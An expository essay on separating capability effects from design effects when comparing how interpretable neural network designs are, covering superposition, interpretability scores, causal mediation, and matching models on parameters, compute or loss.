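# Controlling for capability when comparing how interpretable different models are

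## What is compared, and why capability gets in the way

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained neural network respond to and how they combine to produce an output. Some of this research compares models. Researchers build a network with a new design, or train an ordinary network in a new way, then score how well people or a judging program can understand its parts, and report that the new model is more interpretable than a standard one.

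Papers that present a more interpretable model often also report, with less emphasis, that the model is worse at its task. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, reported interpretability gains of up to 103% over GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for a design called CRATE. CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, separated two kinds of internal signal that a standard language model mixes together. Prediction error rose by 2.5% in the version they recommend and by 8% in the version with the most strictly separated parts. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes the loss in performance from its own design as "a modest interpretability tax".

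An interpretability score may change with a model's capability, its size, or how long it trained. If so, part of the reported gain may not come from the design. An ordinary model with the same lower capability might have scored just as well, and usually nobody has checked.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position, measured in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. Validation loss is the average loss over text that the developers kept out of training, so memorising the training text does not help. Lower loss means better prediction. A model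 that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

Small differences in loss can matter. A language model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower gives the correct token about 10% more probability on (geometric) average across all the text it reads. Image classifiers are usually measured by accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of test images they label correctly. "Capability" here means performance on either measure.

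Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, which training sets. Tokens, besides being the units of text, serve as the measure of how much data a language model trained on. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training took. For a dense transformer, the standard type of language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a rule of thumb puts it at

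$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

For each token in training, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter when it reads the token, then about four more operations per parameter in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. Training a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million parameters on 160 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

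Developers who want a better model usually increase parameters and training tokens together. Compute grows with the product of the two, and loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, fitted such a curve to four families of public language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They wrote the loss as $C_m/m^{\alpha} + L_0$, where $m$ is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token) and $L_0$ is the part of the loss that does not depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language. The fit gave $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, so doubling the width removes almost half of the size-dependent part.

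Two models with different losses will nearly always differ in size, data or compute as well, so an interpretability score that depends on any of these will also differ. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that, for models designed to be interpretable, all four of its interpretability measures improved as training compute increased over a thousandfold range. A new architecture can also predict worse than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, so anyone who wants a fair comparison has to choose which quantity to hold equal.

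### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

The main theoretical reason to expect readability to depend on capability is how networks store what they have learned. A neuron is a single unit whose output, its activation, is a number computed from its inputs. A feature is a property of the input that a person could recognise, such as "this text is in French". Neurons that each stand for one feature are easier to interpret, and researchers call them monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) shows one in a small language model that activates on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

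The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks a little like its neighbours being active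 too, but features that are rarely present are rarely active at the same time.

Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like the same mechanism in a real language model. Three neurons each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, yet their sum picks out "social security" almost perfectly. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. A network can spread ten features evenly over ten neurons, so that every neuron responds to a mix of features even though the network has no more features than neurons.

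Superposition also lowers the loss, and this is what ties it to capability. Elhage and colleagues could remove it from their toy networks by penalising activity in the hidden layer, but the loss went up. Liu and colleagues worked out why in a similar toy model. With no superposition, a model of width $m$ represents the $m$ most frequent features and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of everything it left out, $\sum_{i>m} p_i$. With strong superposition it represents every feature, and the loss comes from the overlaps. For $\nu$ directions packed into $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be smaller than

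$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}},$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$ when $\nu$ is much larger than $m$. The error goes with the square of the overlap, so it shrinks as $1/m$. At equal width, the toy models with more superposition had the lower loss. These are small networks on synthetic data and real language models do much else besides, but the implication for comparisons is awkward: a design that suppresses superposition may get cleaner neurons and worse predictions from one and the same change.

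Scaling up a single model design could make its neurons easier or harder to read. They might become easier to read because a bigger model has more room, so features that used to share a neuron can have their own. It is just as reasonable to expect the opposite, because a bigger model predicts better by having learned more, and the features it adds are mostly rare ones, which toy models pack together most tightly. Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether superposition would vanish with scale, stay at a constant share of features, or grow.

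Real models show both effects. Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons. Some facts about people, for instance, got a dedicated neuron only once the model was large enough. Other features split across several neurons as models grew. A small model may have one neuron for all text in capital letters, where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in computer code and for shouting on the internet. Features for parts of speech hardly changed. We therefore can't predict from theory alone whether a capability gap will raise or lower a particular score, and have to measure the effect.

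### Five kinds of interpretability score

Human prediction tasks test whether a person who has seen examples of what activates a unit can predict its behaviour on something new. In the older version, participants see images that activate the unit strongly and weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it. Their score is the percentage they get right, and chance is 50%. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) instead show participants a synthetic image and nine photographs with heatmaps of where the feature is active, then ask them to click on the matching spot in a new photograph. Each click is scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is the most active point. In a second task, participants describe the feature in words, and a separate model rates how well the description fits the images.

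Automated explanation scores use a language model in place of a person. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, and scored each explanation by how well it accounted for the neuron's behaviour. Only about one neuron in 300 scored 0.8 or higher, and the technique worked poorly for larger models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the main variants. In "simulation", a model guesses the activation on each token from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between the guessed and actual activations, from −1 to 1. "Detection" is easier because the model only has to identify which passages activate the unit, and a score of 0.5 is chance. In "fuzzing", the model makes the same judgement about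 marked tokens within a passage. "Purity" measures whether strong activations occur only where the concept is present.

In k-sparse probing, the researcher starts with a concept and goes looking for the neurons. The input is a set of texts with labels, say French or not French, plus the model's activations on them. A simple classifier then has to predict the label from at most $k$ neurons. Gurnee and colleagues report its F1 score on texts it has not seen:

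$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of its "French" verdicts that are right and recall is the share of the French texts that it finds. A high score at $k=1$ means that one neuron nearly suffices. A low score at $k=1$ with a high one at $k=3$ is harder to read. It could mean superposition, or it could mean that the concept is a compound, as "living female soccer player" is, with a clean neuron for each piece.

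Sparse autoencoder measures assess a model indirectly, through a second network. This network, the sparse autoencoder, converts the model's activations $x$ into a long list $z$ in which only a few entries are active, then rebuilds $x$ from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active entries, in the hope that each entry will stand for one feature. Some scores are just the rebuilding error. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six other scores from SAEBench, a standard test suite. They include probing and automated explanation, applied to the entries of $z$, and tests of whether changing a few entries alters one concept while leaving related ones alone.

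Circuit size describes a whole behaviour, while the other scores mostly describe single parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they reduced the model to the smallest set of parts that still reached a loss of 0.15, freezing every other part at its average activation. The score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of connections left, and lower is better. One circuit for the quotation mark task has 12 parts and 9 connections.

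### Interpretable in which sense?

These five scores measure more than one property. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations are a separate category, and they give useful information about a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works.

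Circuit size comes closest to measuring simulatability, though only for one narrow task at a time. Gao and colleagues themselves call it only a proxy, and they spent about a day of a researcher's work on each circuit they wanted to understand. Human prediction tasks and k-sparse probing relate to decomposability. GPT-4's written explanations and sparse autoencoders trained on a finished model are both post-hoc. None of the five provides evidence about algorithmic transparency.

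The scores also diverge in practice. Colin and colleagues tested six image models, and participants felt most confident describing the features of DINOv2 but did worst at locating them. *SAEBench* (2025) found that one type of sparse autoencoder was far better at keeping concepts separate but slightly worse at rebuilding the activations. Van der Ben and colleagues compared that type with the standard one on a small language model, using two automated explanation scores. The types differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation and by 0.01 on fuzzing. Chanin found that rankings from the various measures were moderately correlated for very different autoencoders (an average rank correlation of 0.44) and barely correlated for similar ones (0.08).

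One response is to give up on a common scale. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts simple models for tabular data by Lipton's three kinds of transparency, with decision trees under simulatability and linear regression under decomposability. It then compares the models mainly on predictive performance, on the grounds that interpretability is not directly comparable across such different classes. Lipton asked only that any claim about interpretability fix a specific definition. By that standard, CRATE's 103% is a gain on one variant of the automated explanation score, at one model size.

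## How a capability gap can pass for an interpretability gain

Suppose A is an ordinary model and B is a new design that its developers call more interpretable. Write $I_X(L)$ for the interpretability score of design $X$ at validation loss $L$, on a scale where higher means easier to understand. Papers usually report the raw difference, $I_B(L_B) - I_A(L_A)$, which takes each model at whatever loss it happened to reach. The missing number is $I_A(L_B)$, the score of an ordinary model that predicts only as well as B does. Adding and subtracting it splits the raw difference in two:

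$$I_B(L_B) - I_A(L_A) = \underbrace{I_B(L_B) - I_A(L_B)}_{\text{design effect}} + \underbrace{I_A(L_B) - I_A(L_A)}_{\text{capability part}}$$

The design effect is the difference in interpretability between two models that predict equally well. The capability part involves only the ordinary design, so it would exist even without B.

Say A has a loss of 3.0 and a score of 0.50, and B has a loss of 3.3 and a score of 0.62. The raw gain is 0.12. To split it, someone has to produce an ordinary model with a loss of 3.3 and score that too. Here are four results they might get:

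| Score of A at loss 3.3 | Capability part | Design effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.66 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

If the ordinary model scores 0.58, then 0.08 of the reported 0.12 gain comes from B being a weaker model, and only 0.04 comes from the design. If it scores 0.45, ordinary models get harder to understand as they get weaker, so the raw comparison understates the design's benefit. If it scores 0.66, the design makes the model harder to understand, yet a paper could still report a gain of 0.12. The published scores for A and B are the same in every row, so we can't use them to work out which row applies.

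The raw difference equals the design effect only if A has the same score at both losses. We can't assume it does, because superposition could raise or lower the score as loss changes, and the scores in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* improved steadily with compute.

A weak correlation between capability and interpretability across published models doesn't rule out an effect of capability. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and how well people could locate a model's features ($\rho = -0.48$, $p = 0.33$). They concluded that the low scores of foundation models, which developers pretrain for general use, are "not a capability tradeoff". But they had only six models trained in five ways, so a curve of interpretability against capability for each training method would have just one or two points. Every one of those curves could be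 steep, and the six points together could still show no trend. Six points also give very little statistical power. Even a correlation of −0.77 between segmentation performance and the plausibility of people's descriptions had a $p$-value of 0.07.

### The same problem in robustness and safety research

Image classifiers usually lose accuracy on photographs that someone collected separately from the original test set, and researchers have proposed many techniques to make them more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, checked how much of the improvement was just better classification. They tested 204 models and fitted a baseline $\beta$ to 78 ordinary ones, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test. They then defined the "effective robustness" of a model $f$ as

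$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new photographs. This is the design effect with accuracy in place of loss. For ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the standard ImageNet test, the baseline fitted the ordinary models almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding). Most of the robustness techniques gave no benefit beyond it on natural shifts of this kind. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, and even that didn't always help.

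*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in benchmarks for AI safety. The researchers combined each chat model's results on 12 general benchmarks into one capability score, then measured how strongly that score correlated with safety scores across models. MT-Bench, which people use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 79% correlation with capability, higher than the 68% average correlation among the general benchmarks themselves. A lab could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher MT-Bench score as progress on safety. The researchers also found it hard to guess beforehand which benchmarks would track capability, and they recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark.

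In safety and robustness research, the worry is that when a more capable model looks safer or more robust, some of the improvement comes from its capability rather than from its designers' work on those properties. In interpretability, the suspicious case is often a less capable model that looks easier to interpret, but the remedy is still to measure how an ordinary model of the same capability scores.

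### Confounders and mediators

Switching from A to B can change the score in two ways. Suppose B's training includes a penalty that keeps most neurons inactive most of the time. The penalty directly changes what each neuron responds to. It also makes the model predict worse, and a model that predicts worse has learned different features, which may be easier or harder to recognise. Size, training data and tuning (the choice of learning rate and other training settings) also affect both capability and the score, but they are separate from these two effects of switching.

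*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) gives the standard vocabulary. A mediator lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome, as capability does when the design itself raises the loss. A confounder causes both the treatment and the outcome, creating an association between them that isn't an effect of the treatment. Training data can be a confounder when a lab trains B on its own small dataset and compares it with a downloaded A that someone else trained on far more text. The lab's circumstances then determine both the design and the data, and the data would affect the score whatever the design.

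A fair comparison should remove confounding, but whether it should also hold a mediator fixed depends on which effect one wants to measure. The total effect of a design is the whole change in score from switching designs, with size, data and tuning effort kept comparable and the loss allowed to vary. Holding the loss fixed removes the part of this effect that passes through the loss, an error that Cinelli and colleagues call "overcontrol bias" when the total effect is the target. If the target is instead the controlled direct effect, which is the change in score when both models have the same loss, fixing the loss is the right approach. The design effect defined above is the controlled direct effect at B's loss.

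In practice, a loss gap usually has more than one cause. Of the 0.3 nats between A and B, perhaps 0.1 comes from B's new design and 0.2 from its shorter training run. The 0.2 is confounding, and researchers should control for it whatever question they are asking. The 0.1 is a consequence of choosing B, and the disagreement over whether to control for capability is about this part.

Pearl (2013) illustrates the choice in *Direct and Indirect Effects* with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. A doctor needs the total effect to find out how much the drug helps people given their existing habits. The doctor needs the drug's direct effect, both with and without aspirin, to decide whether to recommend aspirin during treatment.

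Those two direct effects can differ, and so can the design effect at two different losses. Suppose B's developers train it for longer until it too reaches a loss of 3.0, where it scores 0.60. The design effect there is 0.10, since A scores 0.50. If A scores 0.58 at a loss of 3.3, the design effect at that loss is only 0.04. We can then split the same raw gain in two ways:

$$0.12 = \underbrace{0.04}_{\text{design, at 3.3}} + \underbrace{0.08}_{\text{A gets worse}} = \underbrace{0.10}_{\text{design, at 3.0}} + \underbrace{0.02}_{\text{B gets worse}}$$

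Pearl derives both splits in general form and shows that they agree in linear models, which here means that the two designs' curves are parallel. The split at B's loss is usually more practical, because anyone can make an ordinary model worse, while making B as good as A may take more compute than its developers have.

Pearl also separates the controlled direct effect from a "natural" one, which keeps the mediator at the value it would have had without the treatment. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin without treatment, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. Similarly, a design could make weak models clearer and do nothing for strong ones, so that it would look useless at A's loss but good at B's. *Causal Etiology of the Research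 of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the natural effect to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland. The distinction had not come up in earlier work on direct effects because that work used linear models, where the two effects are equal.

### How holding loss equal can introduce bias

Comparing B with an ordinary model that has the same loss can mislead, because loss is a consequence of the design. Statisticians have warned for decades about holding a consequence of the treatment fixed.

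*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) illustrates the danger with an imaginary trial. A school randomly assigns students to a civics class, and researchers later record who votes. To separate the class's effect on voting from its effect on political interest, they compare only the students who have low interest at the end. But the students who stayed uninterested despite taking the class are mostly those who were least likely ever to vote, who in this example are the poorest. The uninterested students who didn't take the class include many who would have become interested if they had. The class can therefore appear to reduce voting even if it didn't.

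They then produced the bias in a real experiment, in which 1,234 participants read a short biography of a state judge. Some participants' version added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. After reading the biography, participants rated how far they felt from the judge politically. When the researchers controlled for this rating, the estimated drop shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Among participants who felt close to her, the estimate became a gain of 0.26. The mention of Trump had made the judge seem more conservative, so the participants who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals, 35 had conditioned on something that the treatment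 could have affected.

A medical example comes closer to the situation with models. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. Smoking is a common cause of low birth weight. If the mother doesn't smoke, something else made the baby small, possibly malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be far more dangerous. VanderWeele, quoted in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, calls this "an unfair comparison" between the two groups of mothers.

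B has a loss of 3.3 because of its design. An ordinary model with the same loss must have some other handicap, such as a smaller size, a shorter training run or poor data. Each of these can change the interpretability score for reasons unrelated to how well the model predicts, so matching the two models on loss still leaves a difference that can affect the comparison. A regression across many models that controls for loss has the same problem unless it also accounts for these other differences.

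So $I_A(3.3)$ may not be a single number. A smaller version of A might score 0.58 at that loss, and an early checkpoint of the full-sized A might score 0.45. The design effect for the same model B would then be 0.04 or 0.17, depending on how someone made A worse. I think this problem is more serious than the choice between total and direct effects, because it remains even after everyone agrees to compare at equal loss.

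Model builders have an advantage over doctors here. Pearl notes that measuring natural effects would mean testing the same patients both with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. A lab can train the same design as often as its budget allows, and it knows how it weakened each copy. It can make A worse in several ways and see whether the score at a given loss stays the same. In robustness research, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that training on a random subset of the data lowers a classifier's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged. Whether interpretability scores are similarly stable has to be checked separately for each score.

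Whether two models have equal loss also depends on the test data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when the two groups were matched on ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when they were matched on a YFCC test. A model tends to do worse on a test drawn from the other group's training data, so a baseline that uses this test to predict accuracy on shifted data predicts too low a figure, and the model looks more robust than it is. In another comparison, ImageNet models exceeded the baseline by 3.9 percentage points when it used one test and by 0.6 points when it used two. Two language models with equal loss on web pages may likewise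 have very different losses on computer code.

Montgomery and colleagues tell experimenters never to condition on a consequence of the treatment. That is good advice for a randomised trial, where the unadjusted comparison is already unbiased. Comparisons between released models are rarely unbiased, since different labs built them with different data and budgets. Rosenbaum's *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (1984) argues that in observational studies like these, adjusting and not adjusting can each produce bias. Rosenbaum thought adjustment might be advisable in two situations. One is when the later variable stands in for an earlier one that nobody recorded, as test scores in the second year of high school can stand in for earlier scores. Loss can similarly stand in for undocumented tuning or data quality. The other is when the groups differ greatly on a variable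 that the treatment shouldn't have changed much. If a minor architectural change comes with a huge loss gap, something else about the training probably caused the gap. In both situations, Rosenbaum advised testing how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable.

### Which comparison to use

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common fault in interpretability research, in which the method recovers a different quantity from the one the claim implies. The claim "This design makes models more interpretable" could imply several quantities, and people with different purposes need different ones.

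A developer with a fixed training budget needs the total effect at equal compute. They can train either A or B, each with its own loss and score, and both numbers matter to the decision. Adjusting the score for the loss would describe a model the developer isn't going to train.

Someone who needs a certain level of capability should instead compare the designs at that level. For example, a hospital that can't use an image classifier below 90% accuracy should compare the two designs at 90%, even if neither model currently has that accuracy. If B has to be larger to reach 90%, the hospital should count the added expense separately from interpretability.

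A scientist who wants to know whether silencing neurons makes them easier to understand needs to measure the direct effect, preferably at several losses and with more than one way of weakening A. The total effect combines the penalty's influence on the neurons with its influence on how much the model learned.

There is a good case against controlling for capability at all. Some designs, such as those that suppress superposition, may always reduce capability. If B uses one of them, comparing it with an equally weak A ignores part of the design's effect. B's neurons are still easier to understand even if that is partly because B has learned less, and a developer who cares more about interpretability than performance should be pleased.

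This argument holds if the developer must choose between A and B, but the developer could also train a weaker version of A. If a small ordinary model scores 0.58 at a loss of 3.3, it provides most of B's advantage, probably with less compute and without a new architecture. The total effect can justify using B instead of the full-sized A, but not crediting the whole 0.12 to the design.

Relying on the design effect alone can also mislead, because a model can have a positive design effect and still be less interpretable than the one the developer already had. Suppose the developer has A, an ordinary model with a loss of 3.0 and a score of 0.50. B has a loss of 3.3 and scores 0.48, while an ordinary model with that loss scores 0.40. B's design effect is 0.08, yet B is both less capable and less interpretable than A. Taori and colleagues found this problem in classifiers trained to resist deliberately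 misleading images. On a test that used the hardest of several neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 without the special training. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful technique to improve on both the baseline and the original model. Few of their 204 models did, and none improved on both by a large margin.

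## What to hold equal: parameters, tokens, compute or loss

Suppose a research group has trained a model, B, with a new design and needs an ordinary model to compare it with. They could choose one that matches B in parameter count, training tokens, compute, loss or benchmark score. Each choice will usually give a different model, and B may look more interpretable than some of them and less interpretable than others.

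*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this choice matters when comparing the quality of model designs. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters in every layer, so it does well for its parameter count but badly for the compute it needs. The Switch Transformer has a huge number of parameters but uses only a few of them on each token, so it does badly for its parameter count but well for its compute. In an interpretability comparison, the same choice determines how capable the ordinary model is, and therefore how much of the raw difference is due to capability.

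### Matching on parameters, tokens or compute

Researchers match total parameters by widening or narrowing the ordinary model. This is easy to do and report, but it leaves compute and loss free to differ, and it favours designs that do a lot of arithmetic with each parameter. Dehghani and colleagues give an extreme example from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch like a token. A model with patches 8 pixels wide has 86.5 million parameters and needs 78.5 billion operations per image, while one with patches 64 pixels wide has 95.3 million parameters and needs 0.93 billion. The two would count as nearly matched on parameters, although the first does 84 times as many operations.

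Parameter matching is hardest for mixture-of-experts models such as the Switch Transformer. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a small number of them. A model's active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. If a mixture-of-experts model is compared with an ordinary model that has the same number of active parameters, the two do roughly equal arithmetic per token, but the mixture-of-experts model has far more parameters in total, which favours it.

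A mixture-of-experts model can have a lower loss than a dense model with the same number of active parameters but a higher loss than one with the same total. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) trained a small mixture-of-experts model that reached a validation loss of 1.579. That was 0.076 nats lower than a dense model with equal active parameters (1.655) and 0.018 nats higher than one with equal total parameters (1.561). *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports the same reversal for a different design. In that comparison, the dense model with equal total parameters did about 93 times as much arithmetic in the layers that the experts replace.

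The amount of training can change the result too. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixture-of-experts models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens but better after 4 billion. The extra parameters also help with some skills more than others. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that adding experts helped models memorise a phone book but didn't consistently help them find shortest paths in unfamiliar graphs, where active parameters predicted performance better. Extra experts also give a model more neurons to spread its features over, which might change an interpretability score for reasons unrelated to routing.

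Matching on tokens means training both models on the same text, preferably in the same order. This removes data as a confounder, so it is worth doing no matter what else researchers match. If they match only tokens, the comparison favours the larger model, or the one that uses more compute per token.

To match on compute, researchers give both designs the same number of training operations. This suits a developer with a fixed amount of compute, and it favours whichever design gets more out of each operation. The comparison can mislead in two ways. First, the number of operations is only a theoretical measure of the compute a model needs. A network in which most weights are zero could in principle skip most of its arithmetic, but Dehghani and colleagues note that current hardware does this far less efficiently than it runs dense networks. Second, an ordinary model that has been shrunk to match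 on compute may do badly just because it has so little capacity. In one comparison that Dehghani and colleagues criticise, the new model had 425 million parameters and 40 layers, while the compute-matched baseline had 20 million parameters and 6 layers.

### One loss, many recipes

None of these criteria makes the two models equally capable. Researchers can do that more directly by matching validation loss, as Gao and colleagues did when they compared circuits in sparse and dense models. Loss matching leaves parameters, tokens and compute unequal, so it favours designs that need more of them. If B needs ten times the compute to reach a given loss, a loss-matched score won't reflect that, so researchers have to report the compute alongside the score.

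Matching on loss also doesn't pick out a single ordinary model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $D$ tokens. People often call it the Chinchilla formula, after a larger model that the researchers then trained to test their conclusions:

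$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the part that no amount of size or data removes. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Since a smaller second term can make up for a larger third one, many combinations have the same sum. For a loss of 2.58, the formula gives these, among others:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) |
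|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 12.6 billion | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 0.4 billion | 54 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 0.2 billion | 208 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ |

Any two of these models would count as loss-matched, though the largest has ten times the parameters of the smallest and trained on about a sixteenth of the text. The two middle models also use the same compute to within 8%, so matching on both loss and compute still allows a 2.5-fold difference in size. Matching on compute alone doesn't equalize loss either. A model with 0.2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens uses as much compute as the one with 1 billion parameters, but the formula gives it a higher loss of 2.64.

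The coefficients are illustrative. They describe one architecture, one dataset and one way of cutting text into tokens, and the fit itself had problems. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and fitted the formula again. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made things worse. Their version is

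$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}.$$

With these numbers, the two middle models in the table have losses of 2.53 and 2.56, and the smaller one would need about 73 billion tokens to match the larger one's loss. The trade-off between size and data remains, but a group that wants two models with equal loss should measure the losses rather than rely on a published formula.

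### Two ways to weaken a baseline

Suppose B has a loss of 2.70, and the ordinary model, with 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, has a loss of 2.58. To match B's loss with a worse ordinary model, the group could, by the original formula, train the same model on only 9.7 billion tokens or train a model with 0.42 billion parameters on all 20 billion.

Using a checkpoint from the existing run would save money on the first option. However, developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, as training goes on, and at 9.7 billion tokens of a 20-billion-token run it is still fairly high. Hoffmann and colleagues found that such a checkpoint has a higher loss than a model whose learning-rate schedule was designed to finish at that point. A checkpoint with a loss of 2.70 would therefore come somewhat later in the run, and its training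 would still be unfinished.

Both weakened models now predict as well as B. The one stopped early has all its neurons but has learned from less text, while the small one has had time to learn many rare features but has fewer neurons to store them in. If superposition drives the score, the small model may have to pack its features more tightly, which would make its neurons harder to describe. But the half-trained model's neurons may also be harder to describe, because they may not yet correspond to particular features. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger, and the answer may depend on which score is used.

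Evidence on how such models behave is more reassuring, up to a point. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied checkpoints of OPT, Meta's family of language models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At equal perplexity (the exponential of the loss), models of different sizes made similar predictions. The exception was text that the researchers generated to be more likely under the 125-million-parameter model than under a 30-billion one, which tended to be grammatical but slightly absurd. All the models first got better at predicting this text. The smallest model kept that improvement, while the larger ones later got worse at predicting it. A large model stopped early and a small model trained to the end can therefore make similar predictions on average but differ in particular cases.

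Two models with similar predictions can still have different interpretability scores, because the scores depend on what happens inside the model. A group comparing a new design with a stronger baseline should therefore weaken the baseline in two ways, once by making it smaller and once by training it for less time. If the two baselines score differently, the group should report a range for the effect of the design and note that the score depends on size or training time as well as on capability.

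### Comparing losses across tokenizers

Losses per token aren't comparable between two models if their tokenizers cut text into tokens differently. A tokenizer with longer tokens gives the model fewer predictions to make on the same passage, but each one is harder because it covers more text. The loss per token can then be higher even if the model predicts the whole passage better.

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which is a property of the text and not of the tokenizer. In the form that *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives, the conversion from a per-token loss $L$ in nats is

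$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}.$$

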